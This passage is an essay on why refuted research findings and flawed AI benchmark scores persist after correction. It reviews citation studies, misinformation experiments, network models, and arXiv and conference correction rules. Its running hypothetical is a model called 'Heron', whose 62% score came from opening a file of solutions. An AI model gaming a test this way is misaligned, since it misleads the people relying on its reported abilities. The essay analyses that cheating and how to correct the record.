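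Hardwicke and colleagues chose these cases because the replications were prominent and had at least 23 times as many participants as the originals. Four hand-picked cases don't give an average for psychology, but citing authors were more likely to hear about these replications than about most.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used a larger and less selective sample of 80 papers. Three projects had tried to replicate experiments from these papers, which appeared in leading psychology and economics journals and in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

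That gap has attracted the most attention, but it says little about persistence because it existed before anyone had published the replications. What matters here is how much it narrowed afterwards. If F is the average yearly number of citations for papers that failed and R is the average for papers that replicated, the narrowing is

(F − R) before − (F − R) after

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated that the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated narrowed by 1.2 citations a year after the replication results were published, with a standard error of 0.9. The data therefore fit anything from no narrowing to about three citations a year, which would still leave most of the gap.

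The size of the gap is open to doubt. In the psychology project alone, it is small and not statistically significant, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge. The follow-up was also short. The *Nature* and *Science* replications came out in 2018, which left one full year for citations to those papers to fall. The projects also usually repeated only one experiment from each paper, so a failed replication does not refute the whole paper. There is better support for the finding that citations barely responded. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, a separate analysis of 95 replications from the psychology project, found little evidence that citations adjusted, under several statistical models and definitions of a successful replication.

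The figure of 153 was misreported as it spread. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less", meaning that they had 153 fewer citations. A UC San Diego press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, an article in the magazine Horizons, changed it to "over 150 times more often", which turns a difference into a ratio. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog with the same title as the paper, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), pointed out the confusion after its writer checked the original.

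### How often later authors mention the refutation

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read roughly 2,000 later papers citing the experiments that had failed to replicate. Only 12% acknowledged the failure, even though the researchers counted any mention of mixed evidence as an acknowledgment.

Biomedical authors rarely mention a retraction when they cite the retracted paper, even though retraction is a more formal step than a failed replication. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) matched 7,813 retracted papers with a large collection of open-access biomedical articles and found 13,252 passages that cited one of the retracted papers after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of these (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The citations appeared in much the same parts of articles as before the retractions, mainly introductions and discussions.

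Hsiao and Schneider looked for acknowledgements of a retraction by searching for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn" within five sentences of the citation and checking whether the article cited the retraction notice. They read every match to remove false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms". But the search could miss an author who wrote only that the data were later found to be fabricated, so the true share of citations that acknowledged the problem is probably somewhat higher. Journals also sometimes retract papers for reasons unrelated to the results, so not all of the other 94.6% of citations relied on something false.

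Some authors who cite a retracted paper may never have seen a retraction notice. In one earlier sample that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 52 of 233 retracted papers were not clearly labelled as retracted. In a separate check of six databases, two labelled every retracted paper and one labelled none.

Three quarters of the retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's citation data received six citations or fewer after the year of retraction, while one received 844. A small number of papers therefore account for a large share of the citations made after retraction.

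The share of authors who mention a refutation varies widely between cases. The table combines these studies with two earlier ones that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, both on famous retractions.

| Refuted work | Later citations examined | Share that mention the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| Experiments that failed to replicate | about 2,000 | 12% |
| Beta-carotene and cancer | 16 | 31% |
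| Vitamin E and heart disease | 112 | 39% |
| Two retracted Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Estrogen and dementia | 47 | 66% |
| Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, after full retraction | 502 | 71.7% |

The first row counts passages, the others mostly count articles, and the three rows on supplements and hormones count only articles that cited the main contradicting trial. The results still differ too much for counting methods alone to explain, and publicity is a likely reason.

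A high share of citing papers that mention a retraction can still be misleading. Many authors cite Andrew Wakefield's paper because it was retracted, as an example of bad science or a cause of vaccine refusal. If 70 of 100 later papers discuss a retraction as a scandal and the other 30 rely on the result without mentioning any problem, then 70% mention the retraction, but none of the papers that rely on the result do. A useful measure of persistence would count only papers that use the result as evidence.

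Counting direct citations also misses people who pick up a result second-hand. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper in which 35 later articles repeated its methods or results. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on the retracted information without citing the retracted paper.

### How a claim gathers support

Citing a claim second-hand can make it look much better supported than it is. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps every English-language paper in a medical database that discussed one claim, that the protein β amyloid builds up in and damages the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. The map contains 242 papers, joined by 675 citations about the claim.

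Only 10 of the papers relevant to the analysis contained experiments that tested whether the protein and related molecules were present as claimed. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, so citation rates varied with the findings rather than with who reported them.

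Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Four reviews by one research group, none with new data on the claim, lay on 95% of the chains. There were 220,553 supporting chains, but that number can exaggerate the support because chains multiply much faster than evidence or opinions do. For example, if ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations produce 40 chains from a paper to an experiment. Citation counts give a better sense of scale. By 2007 there were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

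Some later papers also changed the meaning of the evidence they cited. One study had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. Other authors stated as fact that the protein appears before other damage, citing papers that had offered this only as a hypothesis. Greenberg then obtained nine funded grant applications that discussed the claim and found one-sided citation or unsupported statements of fact in eight.

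Greenberg's study covers a single claim, which he chose because it mattered to patients and many specialists seemed to accept it. The study examines how the claim was cited, not whether it is true. Deciding whether a sentence supports or criticises a claim takes judgment, and a second researcher checked 17% of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Studies that favoured the operation cited one another heavily, but only two cited a paper that questioned whether it worked. Neither case shows how common the pattern is.

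In AI, score trackers and the comparison tables in model reports are close equivalents of these reviews. A reader who sees the same score on three trackers may take it as three confirmations, even when all three entries came from one launch post.

### Examples from machine learning

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call for machine learning conferences to publish critiques. They say that peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques is scarce, and they rely on examples, several of which involve their own work.

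The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning a document into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with others, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said that the other author's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to find and piece together the internet comments where he said so. Many of the citations may credit the method without relying on the disputed results, so the total shows how widely the paper is known rather than how many people were misled.

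In a second example, an influential 2019 paper argued that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, exploit real patterns in the data that people don't notice. The online journal *Distill* published a critique the same year, which has 2% as many citations as the original paper. If both counts come from the same database, at most 2% of the papers that cite the original also cite the critique, which is lower than any share in the table above. But researchers could have discussed the objection without citing that article, and a critique can limit a paper's argument without refuting its results.

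An error can also spread through later calculations. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a model's output shifts when it writes several answers and keeps the best one. They presented the formula as exact, and other studies used it to study what happens when training pushes a model too hard towards a flawed measure of quality. Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit, which can be well above the true value. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct calculation changes those studies' results. A citation count would not distinguish the studies that depend on the formula from those that cite the paper for other reasons.

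Some corrections never enter the citation record. One researcher found that a paper had made a new training method look better by comparing it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher posted the problem on Twitter instead of writing a paper about it, saying that the field would not value one. Authors who repeat the original claim then have no paper to cite against it, and the refutation would not appear in a study of citations.

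### Following a benchmark score

Benchmark scores are harder to trace than any of these papers. A model report contains dozens of scores, so a citation of the report does not show which one the author used. The climate policy paper that repeated GPT-4's bar exam ranking cited OpenAI's technical report, which authors cite for many other reasons. Newspapers, launch posts and score trackers often give no formal citation. In the imaginary Heron example, the policy paper did not include the benchmark's name or the score.

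AI evaluation scores also stay current for much less time than medical papers. Hsiao and Schneider ignored citations from the calendar year of a retraction to allow for publication delays. That is sensible for medical journals, but the same rule would exclude every SWE-bench Verified score that Anthropic reported in summer 2026, months after OpenAI advised others in February to stop using the benchmark. A study of AI scores would need to allow days for a tracker, weeks for a launch post and months for a journal article.

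The medical and psychological studies suggest how to design a similar study of AI evaluation results. Researchers would first list all the challenges published in a set period, using sources such as audit papers, leaderboard change logs and reports of software faults. They would then check which scores stayed in use. Listing the challenges first avoids the bias of starting with well-known scores that stayed in use despite being challenged. Researchers would also record whether each challenge disputed a score or demonstrated an error, and pair each challenged score with an unchallenged one that has a similar benchmark, developer and release date.

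Researchers could then look for uses of each score by searching for the model and benchmark names together with the number, a rounded form of it, or a phrase such as "six in ten". They could also compare saved copies of trackers from different dates. To estimate how many uses the search misses, they could read a random sample of AI policy papers and news articles in full.

People who don't know which scores critics had challenged could then decide whether each passage uses the score as evidence. A second group could check those passages for any mention of the challenge. Keeping the two jobs apart would stop a coder's opinion of the challenge from affecting what counts as evidence. Two measures would follow:

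persistence = uses as evidence without a mention ÷ all uses as evidence

relative use = (challenged, after ÷ before) ÷ (unchallenged, after ÷ before)

Suppose authors use a challenged score as evidence 40 times in the three months before the challenge and 20 times in the three months after, and 16 of those 20 uses don't mention the problem. Uses of the matched score fall from 40 to 30. Persistence is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, but relative use is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67, so the challenged score was used a third less than expected. Reporting only persistence would make the correction look like a near-total failure, while reporting only relative use would hide how few of the remaining users mention the problem. The vitamin E studies show the same pattern, with citations falling steeply but a large share of the remaining ones still favourable.

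Researchers could also trace where each author got the number. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two irrigation statistics, one on food and one on water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It measured how many citation chains ended in a document that stated the figure without a source or didn't contain it at all. The bar exam entry on LLM Stats would fall into the second group, since it links to a paper that doesn't report the score of 0.900. Tracing would also show which copies led to the most later uses. If half of those uses came from one tracker, correcting that tracker would do more good than contacting dozens of authors.

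Even a complete citation record would not show what authors knew. Someone who repeats a score without mentioning the challenge may not have heard of it, may have disagreed with it, or may have decided to leave it out. Tatsioni and colleagues read the citing passages in their samples and still wrote that such explanations can be difficult to tell apart. Greenberg suggested that many authors may have been unaware of the contrary experiments, but could not confirm this from the citation network.

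## What experiments and formal models say about corrections

Experiments, unlike citation records, can show what people believe after they have definitely seen a correction. Corrections usually help, but some people keep reasoning from the false information. Formal models can address another possibility, that people would accept a correction but never see it.

### The warehouse fire

In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment, students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read about the paint and gas were more likely to use them to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.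 According to Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, it occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction.

*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants answered six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened, by dividing ten points among four answers. One answer to each question relied on the paint and gas. Someone who spread the points evenly would give those answers 15 of the 60 points. The control group gave them 15.8 on average, and the group that had read the false message gave them 21.7, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. This is less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.08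 to 1.29.

The average effect across many experiments is much smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. After a correction, the misinformation's remaining influence was equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant.

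The effect also depends on the material. *Did he or didn't he?* describes three experiments on false accusations against a person. One found a small continued influence, and the other two found none. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 42% of participants still held a false belief about a real issue after its retraction, compared with 68.5% in an earlier study that used an invented social theory. The researchers suggest that existing opinions protected people in the newer study. If so, a false score on an unfamiliar benchmark may be harder to correct than one on a benchmark that readers already have opinions about.

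### A misleading average

A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. That conclusion came from averaging two different measurements. One was how much a correction lowered belief in the false claim, counted as positive, and the other was how much of the claim's effect remained afterward, counted as negative. If a false claim raised belief by 40 points and a correction lowered it by 20, the average would be zero even though the correction had removed half of the claim's effect.

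*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) separately analysed how much corrections reduced false beliefs and how much false belief remained. The reduction was 0.48 standard deviations, and the remainder was 0.39. Simmons warns against citing either number because the underlying studies are so different. But both effects were clearly present, which is consistent with corrections working partially.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that correcting science misinformation has little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, checked the same 52 papers and judged that only six (11.5%) did so. They say they never claimed that corrections have no effect, and they put the effect at 0.39.

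They also defend pooling the two effects, because only 28% of the experiments measured both and publication bias seemed to push them in opposite directions, so combining them gave a more balanced set of results. These are reasons to want a combined measure, but an average near zero still doesn't mean that corrections fail. The lower count of misreadings also relies on a distinction few readers would notice. One paper cited the meta-analysis as confirming the "ineffectiveness" of debunking, and Chan and Albarracín didn't count this as a misreading because the paper referred to their combined "debunking effect" rather than their "correction effect".

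### Why a replacement helps

Johnson and Seifert also found that a correction works better if it offers another explanation. Once the paint and gas are ruled out, readers of the warehouse story have no cause for the fire. If the correction adds that the fire was arson, they can replace the old explanation. *The continued influence effect and situation models* supports the view that the effect arises because people fail to update their mental picture of the events. Another possibility is that the false information and the correction compete in memory, and the false information sometimes comes to mind first.

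Restating the error in a correction seems to help too. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tracked readers' eye movements and found that false information had less influence when the correction explicitly reminded people of it. This is evidence against an older worry that repeating a false claim to deny it makes people believe it more.

A correction may introduce a false claim to people who hadn't heard it. In two of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments, as Laurent and colleagues describe them, the control group read only the correction, which mentioned the reported paint and gas. These participants referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the original false message. Either the correction had given them the idea, or it had worked so well in the other group that no difference remained.

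The imaginary model Heron scored 62% on Lockpick because it had opened a file of solutions, and its corrected score is 47%. These findings favour a notice that gives the corrected score and explains why the original was too high over a notice that the score is "under review".

### A retracted study and its readers

Greitemeyer's 2014 experiment used a retracted scientific paper, which is closer to the situation of someone citing a discredited evaluation. *The Undead Findings are Among Us* (Zwaan, 2014) describes the design. Two groups of psychology students read a summary of a study reporting that people behave more helpfully after moving upwards, for example on an escalator. A third group didn't read it. All the students rated the link between height and helpfulness and wrote down their ideas about it. One of the two groups that had read the summary then learned that the data were fabricated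 and that there was no evidence for the link. That group ended up believing in the link less than the other group that had read the summary, but more than the group that hadn't.

Students who had thought of more explanations for the link kept more of their belief in it. This suggests that they kept the explanations after the evidence for them was gone.

The result is weak, however. With 155 participants, the main comparison had a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A commenter on Zwaan's post calculated a Bayes factor of about 1, which means the data fit a lasting effect and no effect about equally well. Zwaan called for a replication.

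It is also unclear how the result would carry over to researchers. Zwaan points out that they could be more susceptible than students, because reading the full paper would help them think of explanations, or less susceptible, because they take retractions more seriously.

Unlike these materials, a score table can be copied without any explanation of the result, or even any belief about the model. The continued influence effect therefore probably has little to do with most copied scores. It is more relevant to conclusions that people draw from a score. An analyst who decides that Heron is good at hacking because it learned from security reports may keep that view after accepting that its 62% score was wrong. The blog post that described the critique of GPT-4's bar exam ranking and later relied on the old percentile looks like an example of this, though careless editing would produce the same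 text.

The experiments also ensure that everyone in the corrected group sees the correction, usually within minutes, so they don't measure how many readers of a newspaper, a tracker or a policy paper would ever see one.

### Language models as readers

People increasingly ask AI models to find and summarise research, so corrections also have to reach the models. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download, without web search, on 161 retracted papers that had received unusually heavy attention in the news and on social media. Journals had retracted all of the papers before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The study gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

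| Model | Retracted papers recognised, of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The correct answers weren't lucky guesses. When Thelwall gave the models titles and abstracts from about 34,000 other papers, they wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers. They also tended to recognise the same retracted papers. All three identified 14 of them, while independent guessing at the same rates would have produced less than one such paper. But all three missed 125 retracted papers, and when a model reported a retraction, the details it gave were usually wrong.

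The explanation a model gave for a wrong answer was often that the text contained no sign of a retraction. The models apparently checked the abstract for a label and did not use whatever they had learned about the paper in training. The comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and for these the models got eight of nine answers right when given the full text. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a warning attached to the document is more useful to a model than one published elsewhere.

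The models couldn't judge papers reliably enough to make up for a missing label. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the ordinary papers, Gemma 3 flagged errors in at least 97% of the papers from every journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found only two plausible cases.

A 2025 study by Thelwall and others suggested that models might never take a retraction into account when answering a question about an article. The 2026 test helps explain why, since a model cannot warn users about a retraction it fails to connect with the paper. Neither result gives an error rate for the assistants most people use in late 2026, which are stronger and can usually search. Thelwall expects search to solve much of the problem if the model uses it.

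#### How an old number stays in circulation

Models learn facts mainly from repetition. If 200 web pages give Heron's score as 62% and five give the corrected 47%, the wrong number appears 40 times as often in a model's training data. The correction may also be on a page that discusses Lockpick's test environment and barely mentions Heron, so the model is unlikely to associate the correction with Heron. And a correction published after a model's training data ends cannot be in its memory. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff, for example, is June 2026, a month before OpenAI announced that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken.

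Searching the web helps only if the search finds the correction. An assistant looking for GPT-4's bar exam result could find OpenAI's unchanged launch page and a score tracker that lists 0.900. If it repeats the number and someone publishes the answer, later models could learn the number from that page too. Thelwall's test did not measure this loop. A simple first test would be to ask assistants for each score on a list of challenged results, with and without search, and count how often they give the old number and how often they mention the challenge.

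### How selective publication creates accepted facts

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a scientific community comes to treat a false claim as settled. Researchers test the claim repeatedly. Each test supports a false claim with probability α, the false positive rate, and fails to support a true one with probability β, the false negative rate. Journals publish every supportive result but only a share ρ of the unsupportive ones. Readers update their beliefs correctly from the published results, except that they don't know others are missing. Testing stops when belief in the claim is close enough to 0% or 100%.

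For a false claim, the share of published tests that support it is

α / (α + (1 − α)ρ)

If the false-positive rate (α) is 5% and journals publish every result, 5% of the published tests of a false claim will support it. If journals publish every supportive result but only one in 20 unsupportive ones, the share rises to 51%.

An even split between supportive and unsupportive published results moves readers toward believing a claim. A supportive result should appear 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, so each one multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by 16. For an unsupportive result, those figures are 20% and 95%, so each one divides the odds by only 4.75. After one of each, a reader who began at 50% is at 77%. If published results on a false claim split evenly, publishing more of them therefore makes the claim look more likely to be true on average.

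With these error rates, the tipping point is at a ρ of about 9%, or about 15% if β is 40%. Real publication rates can fall in this range. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies appeared as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies appeared as negative, which makes ρ about 13%.

Stricter standards of proof don't solve the problem. When published results favour a false claim on average, waiting for more of them can make people more likely to accept it. Publishing more negative results helps, especially for claims that people already believe. Negative results become more surprising as a claim gains acceptance, and in a version of the model where this makes journals more likely to publish them, far fewer false claims become accepted facts.

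Nissen and colleagues also modeled a case where the real false positive rate was 25% but readers still thought it was 5%. Some false claims could then become accepted even if journals published every result. A contaminated benchmark is similar because it gives weak models high scores more often than readers expect.

The model pessimistically assumes that researchers never lose interest in an unresolved claim and that contradictions with other facts never cast doubt on a false one. It also describes a claim that many laboratories test independently, whereas a benchmark score more often comes from one test whose result many people copy. The model applies most directly to AI evaluation where developers run several tests and publish only the flattering results, or where people who cannot reproduce a score don't report the failure.

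### How a retraction gets lost in a network

*The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020) models how a retraction spreads by word of mouth. Each person in the model has heard nothing, believes a false claim, or knows about its retraction. In each round, two connected people meet at random. A person who believes the claim passes it to anyone who has heard nothing. A person who knows about the retraction shares it only with someone who believes the claim, because it wouldn't interest anyone else, and the believer always accepts it.

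If people never stop talking about the claim, the retraction eventually reaches everyone who needs it, but the false belief can spread widely first. On average, it peaked at 40% of people in groups of 10 and 90% in groups of 1,000.

If people in the model share only recent news, however, some keep the false belief permanently because everyone around them stops discussing the retraction before it reaches them. Nobody in the model is stubborn or biased, so persistent errors are not by themselves evidence that people resist correction.

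Under the same condition, a later retraction can work better. Soon after a false claim appears, few people believe it, so someone who knows about the retraction rarely meets anyone to correct. Once the claim is widespread, they can correct someone in almost every conversation.

The model by LaCroix and colleagues leaves out journals, search engines and other outlets that reach many people at once. They suggest that an outlet connected to everyone could eventually eliminate the false belief if it kept repeating the retraction. The model also leaves out people with a reason to protect the original claim, such as researchers who want to keep being cited.

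Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested a related prediction on 5,256 retracted papers. They compared each paper's citations in the five years after retraction with those of unretracted papers from the same journal, year and field that had been cited equally often before the retraction. Highly cited papers lost more citations, partly because they had more to lose, but they also tended to lose a larger proportion. The drop was significantly greater for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with one to eight, though papers in between didn't differ clearly from either group.

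This supports the idea that widely known findings are easier to retract. The study compared famous papers with obscure ones, not early retractions with late ones, so it doesn't show that waiting to retract a paper helps. Retractions of famous papers also receive more attention online, and some of it may come from news coverage, which the network model leaves out.

### Heron's score among 1,000 people

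A small example shows how delay and the rate of sharing interact. Suppose 1,000 people follow AI news, and 100 of them read that Heron scored 62%. The next week, each of the 100 mentions the score to two other people and then drops the subject. Anyone who hears it for the first time does the same a week later. Within each week, every mention goes to a different person, chosen at random. In the first week, 90% of the 200 people told haven't heard the score, so 180 more people now have the wrong number. By the end of the third week, 78% of the group has heard it, and the share levels off at 91%.

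The developer's correction reaches the original 100 readers some time later. The following week, each of them tells a fixed number of randomly chosen people about it, then stops mentioning it. Only people who have the wrong number act on the correction. They stop repeating the number and pass on the correction in the same way. The table shows the share of all 1,000 people who end up with the wrong number.

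| People told by each corrected person | Correction after 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as many as for the score) | 29% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, how many people each corrected person tells matters much more than when the correction arrives. If a share w of the population has the wrong number and each corrected person tells r people, each corrects r × w others on average. The number of new corrections grows only while r × w is above 1. After six weeks, 81% of the population still has the wrong number once the original readers have been corrected. At that point, the correction spreads if r = 2, because each corrected person corrects about 1.6 others. If r = 1, each corrects only about 0.8, and the correction dies out with more than half the population still having the wrong number.

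Waiting helps because the number of people each person corrects depends on the same product, r times the share of people who have the wrong number. After one week that share is only 18%, so even with r = 2 each person corrects about 0.4 others. The correction reaches 36 new people in its first week and 25 in its second, while the score spreads to hundreds. The correction spreads faster later because more people have the wrong number by then.

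Deliberately delaying a correction would still be a mistake. If the original readers hear the correction before they have told anyone, nobody is left with the wrong number. Waiting six weeks means that 91% of people have the wrong number at some point, and some will have used it in a decision. The benefit of waiting also disappears if people lose interest. A correction after six weeks with r = 1 leaves 57% with the wrong number, almost twice as many as a correction after one week with r = 2.

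### Timing, source and what remains untested

A late correction could reach more people but persuade each of them less. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective after a delay, and also when people have heard the false information several times. The experiments behind this finding measure how far a correction changes the minds of people who receive it. LaCroix and colleagues found that delay can help, but their network model measures how many people receive a correction and assumes that it always convinces them. Whether wider reach would outweigh weaker persuasion for AI scores is unknown, though people are likely to lose interest in a score because models are replaced so quickly.

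In both the network model and the experiments, a correction works best when it comes from the source of the error. In the model, this is because the correction follows the same connections as the false claim. In the experiments that Walter and Tukachinsky combined, people also found such corrections more convincing. A related survey, *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 96 Americans to imagine that other researchers had contradicted a finding from a prestigious journal. Belief in the finding fell further if the contradictory report appeared in the same journal than if it appeared in a low-ranked one. These were reactions to an imagined situation, but they suggest that an outsider's audit of a score will have less effect than a correction from the developer that published it.

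None of these experiments used benchmark scores, and neither formal model has been fitted to data on how such scores spread. A direct experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask people who choose AI models for a living to pick one from a table of benchmark scores, then give different groups a corrected number, a warning beside the old number, or a notice that the score has been withdrawn. Asking them to choose again a week later would show whether they remembered the correction and whether it changed their decision. To estimate r, researchers could record how often people who saw the original score and its correction passed on each one.

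## Routes for correcting a result and where each one stops

No one, including the outsider who found Heron's solutions file, can correct every copy of the 62% figure. Each publisher controls only its own documents, and the rules for changing them differ among conference papers, preprints, code repositories and company system cards.

### Conference proceedings

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the largest. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or critics to attach an erratum. No one can force authors to withdraw a paper, and few do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

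Publishers can be just as inflexible. IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many conference proceedings, explained its policy in a reply printed in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. IEEE treats each conference as a stand-alone publication, so there is no later issue in which to print a correction. It will fix an author's misspelled name in its database, but it edits a published PDF only if the file is unreadable. Authors can correct errors in later work, but readers of the old paper may never see the corrections.

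Other proceedings do allow corrections. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps an online archive of papers on language processing. Under the archive's rules (*Requesting Corrections*, 2025), authors can add an erratum or a revised version, and the paper's web page then shows that one exists. When a paper is retracted, the archive stamps "RETRACTED" on every page, strikes out the title and stops supplying the citation file that other authors import into their own papers. But the original PDF stays online, the full conference volume still contains the paper, and the archive can't control how search engines handle the change.

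ICML publishes its papers in an online series, the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). Anyone can propose a fix for a typo on a paper's web page there, but according to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, correcting a mistake in the PDF requires permission from the volume's editor. An author can therefore get an ICML paper corrected if the editor agrees, but an outside critic would have to persuade the editor and, in practice, probably the author too.

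Conferences have more power before publication. During final checks in 2026, ACL found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature, and rejected them. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, NeurIPS and ICLR also consider invented citations grounds for rejection or retraction, so retraction is possible in principle, but it is harder in practice. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) reports that an independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025, and that computer scientists disagreed over whether to retract such papers or let the authors fix them. An invented reference is also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look for the cited paper, whereas proving that a benchmark score is wrong may take weeks of re-grading.

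### Journals

A journal has permanent editors, so a critic can complain to someone able to act. PKP, which develops journal-publishing software, advises editors that the publisher, the author, a reader or another outside party may identify the need for a correction. It distinguishes minor corrections, such as fixing typos, from substantive corrections that change data or figures and from retractions of the whole work. Many journals also print critical comments on papers they have published.

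A journal can retract its own article, but it can't correct other publications that relied on it. Medical researchers combine the results of many trials in systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes a 2025 study called VITALITY, which traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 such reviews. The retracted trials changed the statistical significance of 16% of the affected calculations and reversed the direction of 8.4%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews went into 157 guideline documents. Only 5% of the reviews were corrected after the retractions.

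Under journals' guidance, a review may need correcting if it relied on a retracted paper, but someone first has to notice that it did. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that systematic reviews had cited about 30% of the retracted papers in its sample, and that four separate reviews had included the same retracted study.

A model report that copies rivals' scores is in the same position as these reviews. Journals can do little to correct most AI scores, because developers publish them in launch posts and system cards. For example, the journal version of the Katz paper dropped GPT-4's bar exam percentile, but the figure stayed on OpenAI's launch page.

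### Versions and withdrawals on arXiv

AI researchers post many of their papers on arXiv, a preprint server, before or instead of publishing them elsewhere. An author can replace a paper there at any time. Each replacement becomes a new numbered version, and arXiv shows the newest by default but keeps every earlier one permanently, as *Submission Version Availability* explains. arXiv asks authors to note what they changed. Its daily emails announce replacements only up to the fifth version, to limit noise, according to *To replace an article*.

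A withdrawal also creates a new version, which shows a public reason and has no file to download. According to *Withdrawing an article*, readers can still open the earlier versions, below a banner announcing the withdrawal. Authors write the reason themselves, so the MIT curriculum paper's notice could leave out the faulty 100% score. The server's moderators can force a correction or retraction, but *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) put such cases at less than 0.1% of submissions.

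Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024. About 40% of the withdrawals were for critical errors. The withdrawal rate was 1.3% in machine learning and 1.5% in computer vision, compared with 4.7% and 8.0% in two fields of mathematics. Reasons for withdrawal looked similar across fields, so perhaps one machine learning paper in 200 is withdrawn for a critical error (1.3% × 40% ≈ 0.5%). A gap in a proof can invalidate a whole mathematics paper, but a machine learning author with one wrong score can post a new version or leave the old one up, so the lower withdrawal rate doesn't show that machine learning papers contain fewer errors.

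Critics can post a short "comment on" another arXiv paper, and the original authors may post a reply. *Policies for specific content types* requires the comment to carry the original paper's identifier, but does not require a notice on the original paper's page. Each critic can post only one comment per paper and has to add later points in new versions of it. Opinion pieces about a general problem are harder to post, because arXiv's computer science section now expects review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are unaffected, so a critic with new measurements can still post them.

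### Comments, issues and leaderboard notes

ICLR reviews papers in public on the website OpenReview, where other researchers can comment during the review. Comments appear with the paper but don't amend it or bind the organisers. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from their own experience. Rylan Schaeffer wrote that an ICLR 2025 submission had intentionally suppressed contradictory evidence, and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, rejected the paper. The conference overruled the chair and selected the paper for special recognition. This is only Schaeffer and colleagues' account, and they acknowledge that each of their anecdotes probably has two sides.

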